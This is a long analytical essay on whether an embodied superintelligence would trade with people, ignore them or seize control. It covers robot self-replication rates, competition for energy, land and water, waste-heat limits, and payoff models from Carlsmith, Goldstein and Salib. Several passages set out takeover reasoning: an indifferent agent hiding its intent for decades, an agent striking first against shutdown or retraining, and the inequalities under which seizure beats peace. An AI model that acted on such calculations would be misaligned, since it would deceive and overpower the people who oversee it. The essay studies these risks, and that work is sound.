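In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, but Forethought thinks it could double in about one year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. One estimate is based on American manufacturers, whose output in 2022 was worth nearly half as much as their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in just over two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year.

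The other estimate is of how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at the pace of a very productive person, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this to a year or two, and replacing the human engineers and managers with AI would shorten it again to about a year.

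Growth should also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost halves with every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. At the old rate of one doubling every six years, that would take 54 years.

The third stage is manufacturing with very small machines, which Forethought thinks might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. It compares them to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. The comparison is loose, because fruit flies can't build the other things an economy needs, such as chip factories. Engineers might design machines that reproduce faster than animals, or might find that machines versatile enough to rebuild an economy can't reproduce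 nearly so fast. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could skip humanoid robots and go straight to tiny, partly biological machines. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but says it could take decades.

The one-year estimate for robots is more concrete but may be too optimistic. It assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, whereas people now consume about 80%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long. The estimate based on manufacturers also leaves out mines and power stations, which usually need much more equipment for each dollar of output. A shortage of any one kind of machine could hold up all the others.

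The payback estimate describes a robot that nobody can yet build and whose cost is unknown. At current prices, a Unitree robot that cost $9,200 to make and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in two weeks. If today's robots could do that much work, companies would already be buying every one they could get for their factories.

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. But assembling a robot from delivered parts is a small part of the work of making one. According to a consultant quoted by ECNS, more than half of a humanoid's core components can come from the existing supply chain for electric cars. That helps production grow quickly without new factories, but robots that build robots would still depend on the people who work in that supply chain.

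### What dependence does to an agent's priorities

Suppose the battery agent wants as many batteries as possible and is indifferent to human welfare. As long as it needs miners, electricians and chip makers, it has a good reason to keep them alive and cooperative. A plague or a general strike would stop battery production and eventually shut down the agent too. It might therefore pay for clinics and safer mines.

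Cotra's scale gives a way to measure this reason. Let h be the share of output that the agent would lose without people. Let g be the proportional gain it would get from using everything that people now use, and from no longer having to worry that someone will switch it off. If nothing else matters to the agent, it does better without people when

(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1

Below adequacy, h is 100% and the left side is zero, so no gain could make up for losing the workers. If g is 30%, the agent gains from getting rid of people once h drops below about 23%. It would therefore lose its reason to keep people alive before supremacy, while they were still doing useful work. This calculation leaves out the resources and risk involved in getting rid of them, and it doesn't settle whether the agent would then trade with people or fight them.

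An agent that depends on people also has a reason to reduce that dependence. Workers can strike, make mistakes or discover its plans, so it would gain by helping to design machines to replace them. It might not need to do anything underhand, because people would order most of these machines themselves to save on wages. A patient agent could therefore behave impeccably for twenty years while people replaced the workers.

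Before then, the AI's dependence on people might increase. While AI directs human workers, each worker becomes more productive and so more valuable to it. People might be better paid and better treated than ever, but the AI's reason for treating them this way would weaken as more robot factories were built.

This reason to protect people also covers only those the agent needs. If it needs 50 million workers, that is less than 1% of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the protection extends well beyond them, but not clearly to everybody. The agent also doesn't need anyone to be free, because it can get cooperation through wages, lies or threats. Cotra warns that once it needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

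An agent that cared about people for their own sake would still have a reason to look after them when it no longer needed their work. An indifferent agent that depends on people behaves somewhat like a caring one, so the two could be hard to tell apart.

### Is dependence a safeguard?

Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because people would be as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat this as part of a wider argument about checkpoints:

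1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. Each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is modest, because people who could avoid disaster might still miss every opportunity to do so. The comparison with plants is not very comforting either. People depend on plants completely, but they still clear forests, pull up weeds and breed crops to suit themselves. Their dependence has preserved plants in general, but it has given individual plants little protection and no control over how people treat them.

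Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives are unpromising. The superintelligence could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, break into computer networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would disrupt society. They conclude that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help.

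Their examples do not fully support that conclusion. For now, an AI without a body would depend on people for physical work, however intelligent it was. It could make a fortune on the markets, but it could buy lithium only if somebody mined it. Persuasion could influence the workers, but the AI would still need them. Copying itself would make it harder to shut down, but every copy would need chips and power that people maintain.

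Their examples do show that people may not be able to use the AI's dependence on them. To withdraw their labour, workers would have to know that they were serving a dangerous system, agree to stop, and stop together. A technician who replaces a transformer has no idea which programs use the electricity. People also depend on the same infrastructure, so a grid operator who cut off the system's power might cut off hospitals too. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people can reverse delegation only if they still have the knowledge and resources to manage without the system. Workers who spent ten years running a battery plant by following instructions through earpieces might no longer be able to run it themselves.

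An AI's dependence on people is most useful as a safeguard against the AI deliberately wiping them out. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks AI might take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Dependence also doesn't prevent accidents, and it wouldn't restrain an agent that cares only about this week's battery output.

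Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision to build a superintelligence at all a more promising checkpoint. But people would still have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

A fully automated economy may be a better checkpoint than they allow. Nobody could hide the automation of the world's mines, chip factories and power stations, and it would take years even by Forethought's estimates, whereas a laboratory can train a model in private within months. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track how that number falls. Governments could then decide which jobs to reserve for people, and keep enough people trained to do them. But any company or country that held back would grow more slowly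 than rivals that kept buying robots.

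## How much energy and matter there is to compete for

A human body runs on about 100 watts, roughly as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Eight billion people therefore need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. They use about 18,000 gigawatts, because they also heat houses, drive cars and make steel. Feeding them takes far more energy than their bodies burn, since crops turn very little of the light they receive into food. Roughly 3 million gigawatts of sunlight fall on the world's cropland.

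AI uses much less. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts running at full power. Epoch multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and everything else in a data centre. Real consumption is lower because the chips do not always run at full power.

Estimates of the electricity used by all data centres in 2025 vary considerably. Gartner (2026) gives 447 terawatt-hours, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485, and the Energy Institute, as cited in Forbes BiH's *AI gladna energije*, gives 788. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so these estimates put data centres' share between 1.6% and 2.8%.

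The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. At Earth's distance d, that light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², and Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. So

Earth's share = πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. This comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 9,000 times the power people use.

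### Electricity, chips, land and water

Even with so much energy available, AI already competes with people for electricity, because a data centre needs a grid connection in a particular place. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centres than the grids can currently support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, though the IEA expects that they will not build all of them.

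The best evidence on prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available at future times of peak demand. Hammer reports in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. The next three auctions all reached the price cap, at $325 or more. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at peak times would account for about $2.60 a month at the 2024/25 price and $24 at the 2025/26 price. Bills rose by a similar amount in New Jersey, where a typical customer of one utility paid $26.87 a month more from June 2025, and the state's regulator called the auction the main cause.

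Data centres caused only part of this. PJM's independent market monitor estimates that they added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions (Utility Dive, 2026). The estimate compares the real auctions with hypothetical ones without the data centres, some of which are only forecast. Power stations had also closed, and new rules gave wind and solar less credit for being available.

The auctions also set only part of the cost of power. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), found that the total wholesale cost rose by 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Hammer puts the rise at about $38 per megawatt-hour and the monitor's estimate of data centres' contribution at about $11, which would be up to 29% of the rise. The estimate leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of the energy itself or of transmission.

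Elsewhere the evidence is weaker or points the other way. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that linked growing demand to lower average electricity prices across American states. Prices in Virginia, which has many data centres, often rose by less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. The IEA's latest analysis finds no clear relationship yet between data centres and electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

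Both results make sense, because most of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour costs $100. If a data centre buys another terawatt-hour and the grid has room for it, the cost per megawatt-hour falls to $91 for everyone. If the grid instead needs $300 million a year of new equipment and all customers share the bill, the cost rises to $118. Whether AI takes electricity from households therefore depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and, if it doesn't, on who pays to add it.

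American regulators are arguing about who should pay for new power stations. PJM proposed a special auction that would have spread the cost over all customers. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat) reports that the federal energy regulator suspended the plan in September 2026, and that the Department of Energy insisted that large users should pay instead of households. Every party to this dispute is a company, a public body or a household, and no AI system bid for anything. The price would have risen just as much if every chip had been running a question-answering system with no goals.

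The same is true of land. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is about three square kilometres, a small area for Texas but a large one for people who live next to it. If a site runs on solar power, the panels take more land than the buildings. Supplying one gigawatt would take 25 square kilometres of panels that average 40 watts per square metre over day and night.

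Water is also a local problem, because many data centres cool themselves partly by evaporating it. A one-gigawatt site that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, enough for the household needs of about 120,000 people at 300 litres each. Most sites use less, because they release some of their heat into the air without evaporating water. Air quality nearby can also suffer. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked near xAI's data centre in Memphis after the company installed gas turbines.

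An AI without a body can get electricity, land and water only through its owners or other people it pays or persuades. Computing power is a partial exception, because software can take time on chips that already exist, as ROME did to mine cryptocurrency. But software can't make new chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. ROME's mining used extra power, but ROME could not have got a new electrical transformer unless somebody delivered and installed it.

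### How soon growth would heat the planet

Today's AI is a long way from using all the sunlight on Earth, but repeated doubling covers long distances quickly. The number of doublings needed is

doublings = log₂(target power / present power)

Ostrovsky says that the power requirements of data centres have been doubling roughly every year. The IEA expects much slower growth, with the electricity use of AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030, or one doubling every 3.2 years. Starting from Epoch's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the two rates give these results:

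| Power equal to | Watts | Doublings (or years, at one a year) | Years at the IEA's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 | 15 |
| World electricity use in 2025 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 6.8 | 21 |
| World energy use | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 9.2 | 29 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15.3 | 48 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 22.4 | 71 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 53.5 | 169 |

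Neither rate is a forecast for such long periods. Shortages of chips, memory and grid equipment are already slowing construction. To keep doubling every year, AI would probably need robot factories that doubled about as fast. Forethought considers such factories possible, but nobody has built them. The starting figure matters little, because if AI already used 60 gigawatts, every number of doublings in the table would fall by one.

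The fourth row is the most worrying because of waste heat. Nearly all the electricity that computers and factories use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The heat that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or about 0.6°C for Earth. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and such feedbacks could raise the figure to nearly 2°C. This warming would add to the warming from carbon dioxide.

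After three more doublings, the waste heat would equal about 8% of absorbed sunlight and would warm the planet by about 5°C before any feedbacks. At one doubling a year, that is three years after the first noticeable effect. AI would still be using only about 25 trillionths of the Sun's output, so energy in space would not be scarce.

Running out of fuel wouldn't prevent this, because the oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts for about 400 million years. Solar panels on the ground would avoid most of the extra heat, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But to supply the same power, they would have to cover 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa. An industry growing on Earth would therefore either reach the heat limit or need land that people live on and farm.

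Machines could also tolerate more heat than people. A chip that works at 80°C can still shed heat into air at 50°C, a temperature that would kill crops and anyone working outdoors for long. An agent with no concern for people might therefore find the warming only a minor problem and keep building on Earth long after people could no longer live there. Human owners have a reason to stop earlier because they need Earth to stay livable.

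People and machines would compete for riverbanks with cooling water, ports, and land above good ore long before the whole planet warmed. An AI without a body could get these sites only through companies and governments, and governments can refuse planning permission. An agent that controlled the diggers and power stations could ignore a refusal if people had no way to stop its machines.

### The size of the Solar System

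The heat limit gives a growing AI a good reason to leave. In space it could put collectors around the Sun and radiate its waste heat in every direction. Some people who want AI development to go as fast as possible find this reassuring. They argue roughly as follows:

1. The Solar System contains vastly more energy and matter than Earth does.
2. A superintelligence powerful enough to take Earth's resources could also reach the rest.
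3. So it would have no use for Earth's resources and would leave people alone.

Yudkowsky rejects this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a hole so that Earth still gets its light would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't give up the energy just because the loss is tiny, just as Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

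Random generosity would not help much either. If Arnault gave $77 to one randomly chosen cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. He could spend the money on a particular thing if he wanted to, but in Yudkowsky's view the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

This reply defeats the argument as stated. An indifferent agent can take both Earth and the rest of the Solar System, and it would take Earth's share whenever that share was worth more than the effort. The reply depends on the agent always having a use for more energy, which may not be true if it only wants to double battery production once.

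The obvious counter-reply is that the agent might care about people very slightly. Suppose it values human survival at a fraction w of the value it places on all the Sun's energy. It leaves the hole if

w > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI with access to more energy could spare people with less concern for them, though the extra energy wouldn't create that concern. An AI confined to Earth might have to give up most of the energy it could otherwise have to leave people their farmland and a cool climate. With access to the whole Sun, it could do the same by giving up a tiny fraction of its energy, so a concern of one part in a billion would be enough. Yudkowsky says that if an AI cared about people, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running. That figure seems to leave out the energy an AI confined to Earth would forgo by preserving farmland and a cool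 climate.

Leaving a hole in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would lose more of the Sun's energy than Yudkowsky's figure, though still only a small share. Because the Sun is a disc rather than a point, collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap that let through about 13 millionths of its light, most of which would miss Earth. More collectors further out could catch the light that missed. The swarm would also have to aim its waste heat away from Earth. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would get as much power from it as it now gets from sunlight. Together with the light through the hole, that would make the planet nearly 50°C hotter.

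A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to get through the crowded period on Earth first. Suppose that respecting the heat limit would delay its expansion into space by ten years. A perfectly patient agent would hardly mind, because ten years is only two parts in a billion of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left to shine. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year would lose about 65% of the value of everything after the delay. Slight concern for people might persuade the patient agent to wait, but not the impatient one. An agent could therefore cause people's deaths even if it would have been willing to leave them some sunlight a few decades later.

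An agent that cared slightly about people might still give them an outcome they would not choose. The bodies of a thousand people use only 100 kilowatts, so an agent that cared only that humanity continued could keep a small colony and use the rest of the planet. Even slight concern helps only if training produces it, and Yudkowsky thinks developers don't know how to make that happen. The hopeful view is that a system trained on human writing would pick up at least one part in a billion of human kindness, but nobody has measured this in a system that had the power to act on it.

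### Taking the planets apart

Earth has a much larger share of the Solar System's rock and metal than it receives of the Sun's light. It contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An agent that wanted as many batteries as possible would need metals, and most of the material in the Sun and the giant planets is hydrogen and helium. Sparing Earth would then mean giving up a large part of the most convenient supply, and a concern of one part in a billion would not be enough to make the agent do that.

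Gravity would protect Earth for a while, because lifting a kilogram off Earth into space takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury. Earth would therefore be a poor place to start gathering material. But an agent that had already surrounded the Sun to collect its energy could take Earth apart with about a week of the Sun's output.

*On Eating the Sun* goes further and argues that advanced AI would convert at least half of the Sun into computers and other machines, probably within 10,000 years. The physical limits on a computer's speed and memory depend on how much energy it contains, including the energy in its mass, and the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A single agent might hesitate to do something so hard to reverse, but rivals would each have a strong incentive to do it first. Leaving a hole in the collectors to let sunlight through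 to Earth would not help people if the Sun were gone, although an agent that cared about them could use lamps to supply the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth now receives as sunlight.

Software alone can't do any of this. Somebody has to build the collectors and put them in orbit. An AI that directly controlled such a swarm would have a body, though a very unusual one, but until then it would depend on whoever owned the rockets. Those owners might get little warning from dimming sunlight. If the swarm doubled every year and spread evenly between Earth and the Sun, it would block less than 1% of the sunlight until about seven years before completion, and half of the sunlight would disappear in the final year.

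## When an embodied superintelligence would trade, ignore or fight

An agent that runs its own mines, trucks and power stations could trade with the people living nearby, ignore them or take what they have. Its choice depends on what it wants, how strong it is, and how people can help or harm it, as well as on its intelligence.

Even if the agent is indifferent to human welfare, people could matter to it because they could work for it, use things it wants, or stop it.

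### Workers, users and a power that could stop it

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues that people already do most of what a superintelligence would want from servants, because they cheaply build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths. He also thinks that AI would prefer space, because Earth has little to offer it except people and the materials they extract. His argument is less reassuring for a battery agent with its own diggers, because the ore would still be there without human miners and the agent would lose only the miners' labour.

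People also use things that the agent wants. A farmer may grow wheat above a lithium deposit, and a town may drink river water that could cool a data centre. The agent might want both gone even though neither is doing anything to it.

Finally, people might switch the agent off, retrain it, or build another superintelligence with different goals. *The Veto Variable* compares four responses to this power. The agent can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove their power altogether. Compared with complying, the gain from another response is

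gain = q × Δ − c − r × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the response works, Δ is what the agent gains if it does, and c is what it gives up by trying. The agent already expects to lose d because people might intervene. With probability r, the attempt provokes them to intervene, and the agent loses d′ instead.

Suppose complete success is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a one in eight chance of an intervention that would reduce that value by 80. Then d is 10. A lobbying campaign might cost 1, with a 50% chance of saving 6 and a 2% chance of provoking the intervention. The agent would gain 0.6 on average, so lobbying is slightly better than complying.

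An attempt to remove people's power might use up 2 points, with a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of losing the agent everything. Success saves 10 points, but the agent also loses whatever people were supplying. If their work was worth 40 points, the attempt leaves the agent 35 points worse off on average. If the agent has the same goal but its own robots have cut that loss to 2 points, the attempt gains it 1.1 points on average and becomes the best of these options.

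The agent could treat people differently, for example by employing miners, bribing ministers and evicting farmers. It could ignore people who were no use to it, posed no threat and used nothing it wanted, but they wouldn't necessarily be safe. Stock asks how much people worry about a hornets' nest that they destroy.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in the MIRI essay on whether superintelligences would spare Earth's sunlight. Two imaginary countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

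| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs. But it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Economists call this Sylvania's comparative advantage in hot dogs. So Freedonia makes 30 extra buns, swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and both countries finish sooner.

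The example compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Sylvania's land would save it three, Freedonia does better with the land and no Sylvanians. Yudkowsky cites the European arrival in the Americas as a historical case. Europeans could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land.

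Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. After cars arrived, a horse might still have done $3 worth of haulage a day, but if its hay cost $4, its owner saved a dollar a day by getting rid of it. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, calls the comparison with horses one of the most common responses to his claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't make human labour worthless. A commenter on his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, objected that comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat.

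Trade protects people only if their work is worth more to the agent than the resources they use. The average person uses about 2.25 kilowatts, counting heating, transport and industry, which is enough to run one Nvidia H100 chip with its cooling and networking. An agent short of energy would therefore compare the value of each person's work with that of an extra chip, which also wouldn't need farmland.

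Economists' strongest reply is that people and AI face different limits. Econlib points out that time limits what people can do, whereas computing power limits AI. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs however capable AI became, as long as something limited the amount of AI without limiting people.

Suppose an AI could do an hour of a technician's work with six minutes of chip time. If an hour of chip time is worth $300 in battery research, doing that work itself means giving up $30 worth of research. The AI would do better to pay a person $25 for the hour. On this argument, a cleverer AI might pay the technician more, because better research would make its chip time more valuable.

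In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accept this argument only for some kinds of shortage. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it would do best to hire people to maintain its servers, because people can live without AI chips. But if it is short of energy, it would do best to take the world's power stations and let people starve. They add that a powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again.

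That is possible, but the agent would also be trying to end the shortage of chips, and more chips would need more energy. Smith suggests that governments could keep AI scarce by limiting the energy or land that data centres use. Such limits would help against companies, and against an agent too weak to ignore them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, so they need not fall to zero. People may also keep some jobs permanently because "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth" (Restrepo, quoted in Fortune, 2026), and computing power would be used for more important work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this to the old question of whether people would trade with ants.

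In Restrepo's model, however, labour's share of total income approaches zero. If people kept earning $60 trillion a year while the income from computers grew from $60 trillion to $5,940 trillion, labour's share would fall from 50% to 1%. Nobody's wages would have fallen, but an agent that owned the computers could lose every worker and be little worse off.

Unlike horses, people also own land, mines and shares, and could live on the income even if nobody wanted their work. This is a strong reply to the comparison with horses as long as property rights hold, but the agent might be able to take the land without paying.

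### When seizure beats peace

Whether the agent would do that depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should seize control when

p × V − c > T

where p is its chance of success, V is the value of what it would hold after winning, c is the cost of the conflict, and T is the value of peace, including all future trade.

Suppose having the whole planet work on its goal is worth 100 to the battery agent, which still relies on people to run most power stations. It has a 50% chance of winning a conflict, but victory is worth only 60 because so much work would stop. The conflict itself subtracts 10, win or lose. Seizure is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20, while peace is worth 40, so the agent keeps the peace.

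Now suppose that robots have replaced the workers. The agent has a 95% chance of winning, victory is worth 100, and the agent would lose 2 by fighting. Seizure then has an expected value of 93, compared with 40 for peace. People could still keep the peace, but only by giving the agent 93% of everything.

A body affects nearly every term in the inequality. Machines that the agent controls directly raise its chance of winning and let it use what it wins. They also give it more to lose, since people can bomb a mine more easily than they can find every copy of a program. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, but it could still choose to fight, as the agent in the second example does despite a 5% chance of losing.

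The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework for judging when an AI would try to take over includes more of the agent's motives. The agent must first be able to make plans, act on them and consider takeover as one of them. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and bring about what the agent wants.

If those conditions hold, the agent also has to consider how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do, and what else it could do instead. Roughly, it attempts a takeover when

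p × V − (1 − p) × F − c − I > A

F is how bad failure would be, I is the strength of the agent's inhibitions, and A is the value of its best alternative. In the second example, suppose failure counts as −20 and the agent has an inhibition against killing worth 60 points. Takeover is now worth 95 − 1 − 2 − 60 = 32, so the agent prefers peace, which is worth 40. But if it finds a way to take over without killing anyone, the inhibition doesn't apply and takeover is worth 92 again.

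Carlsmith mainly argues that the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on assuming that takeover would be easy and could be done in many ways. If there were only one route, a single inhibition against taking it could be enough to prevent takeover. If there were ten independent routes and training had a 90% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all ten would be about 35%. And if success is far from certain, the agent has to consider the consequences of failure and what it would give up by trying.

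### Property and contracts for machines

People can improve the agent's alternative to fighting. This is the basis of Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, which corporations already have. They begin with a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
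|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" here includes an AI company shutting down or retraining a system whose goals it doesn't like, which the law now allows. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve this. A company could keep the system but give nearly all of the system's computers to a replacement, and the system would have good reason to doubt that the right would last. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it and won the war, no court would be left to enforce it.

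Courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing time of its own. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That isn't quite right. If each round is worth a fraction x less than the one before, even an endless series of 3s adds up to only 3/x, which exceeds 5,000 only if x is below 0.06%. With one bargain a day, the agent could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade. With one bargain of the same size a month, the limit would be about 0.7% a year. The proposal therefore depends on frequent bargains or a very patient agent.

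Even then, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They cite research in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious violence, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about people, but it may not apply to a superintelligence, which could copy itself and might not need the same things people do.

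Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce freely, since all of these could quickly upset the balance. The rights they do propose could upset it more slowly, because an agent that can own property can buy mining trucks, robot factories and power stations, and so acquire a body legally. Salib and Goldstein would make the agent's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, but a robot factory has both peaceful and military uses.

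Stock describes how a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people could spend a century helping them automate everything and then switch itself off. Everything would stop working, and people would no longer know how to run it. Trade makes peace more valuable, but if only one side comes to depend on the other, it also makes a later conflict easier for the side that doesn't.

### Bargains with a growing power

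Wars destroy things, so there is usually some deal that both sides should prefer. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses this idea, which political scientists call the bargaining model of war. If an AI has a probability p of winning and war destroys a share d of everything, then war is worth

p × (1 − d)

to the AI. With p at 50% and d at 20%, each side can expect 40% from war. Any division that gives both of them more than 40% is better for both, even if they hate each other.

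The same reasoning applies to the agent with a 95% chance of winning. It should accept 94% of the planet in return for peace, and people should accept the other 6%, because fighting would give them less. Goldstein gives several reasons why such deals might fail.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 90%, people put their own at 70%, and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, then the AI demands at least 72% and people demand at least 56%. Those shares add up to 128%, so no split would satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely here, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides might bluff. Many people might also assume that AI would always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

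A more serious problem is that an agreement may not last if one side keeps growing stronger. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and that a war in either year would permanently destroy 20% of everything. If people fight now, they can expect 72% of the total in each year, or 144% of one year's total over the two years. If they make peace, the AI's best possible offer gives them everything this year. But next year the AI can demand the 72% it would expect to get from a war, which leaves them 28%. Peace therefore gives people at most 128%, so they do better to attack now.

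The AI can work this out too, and may strike first. It could promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise. Goldstein adds that some bargains would themselves shift power, for example by weakening the AI with an off switch or strengthening it by letting it improve itself. He therefore proposes limiting increases in AI ability. Slow growth would also help, because rational rivals can often adjust a bargain in small steps but have no time to do so when there is a sudden jump.

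A body might make it easier to agree on limits to a war. Goldstein notes that human enemies often limit their wars with obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a rule against bombing cities. A program spread over the internet may have no cities or coastline, so he suggests giving AI systems territory. An agent with mines and factories would already have places that the two sides could agree not to attack.

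His argument concerns AI with roughly human-level power. He grants that bargaining models don't apply when one side is far stronger, just as people don't negotiate with an anthill before stepping on it. An agent that expects to win at almost no cost may still accept a deal, but the deal need only leave people slightly better off than defeat would. Whether they get more than that depends on what the agent cares about.

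### Five priorities

Suppose that several embodied agents differ only in what they want. Each has a 90% chance of winning if it tries to seize control, and trying lowers its score by 5 points. The table scores each outcome by the agent's own goal. The numbers are invented, mainly to illustrate which differences matter.

| Priority | Peace | Winning | Losing | Average from trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
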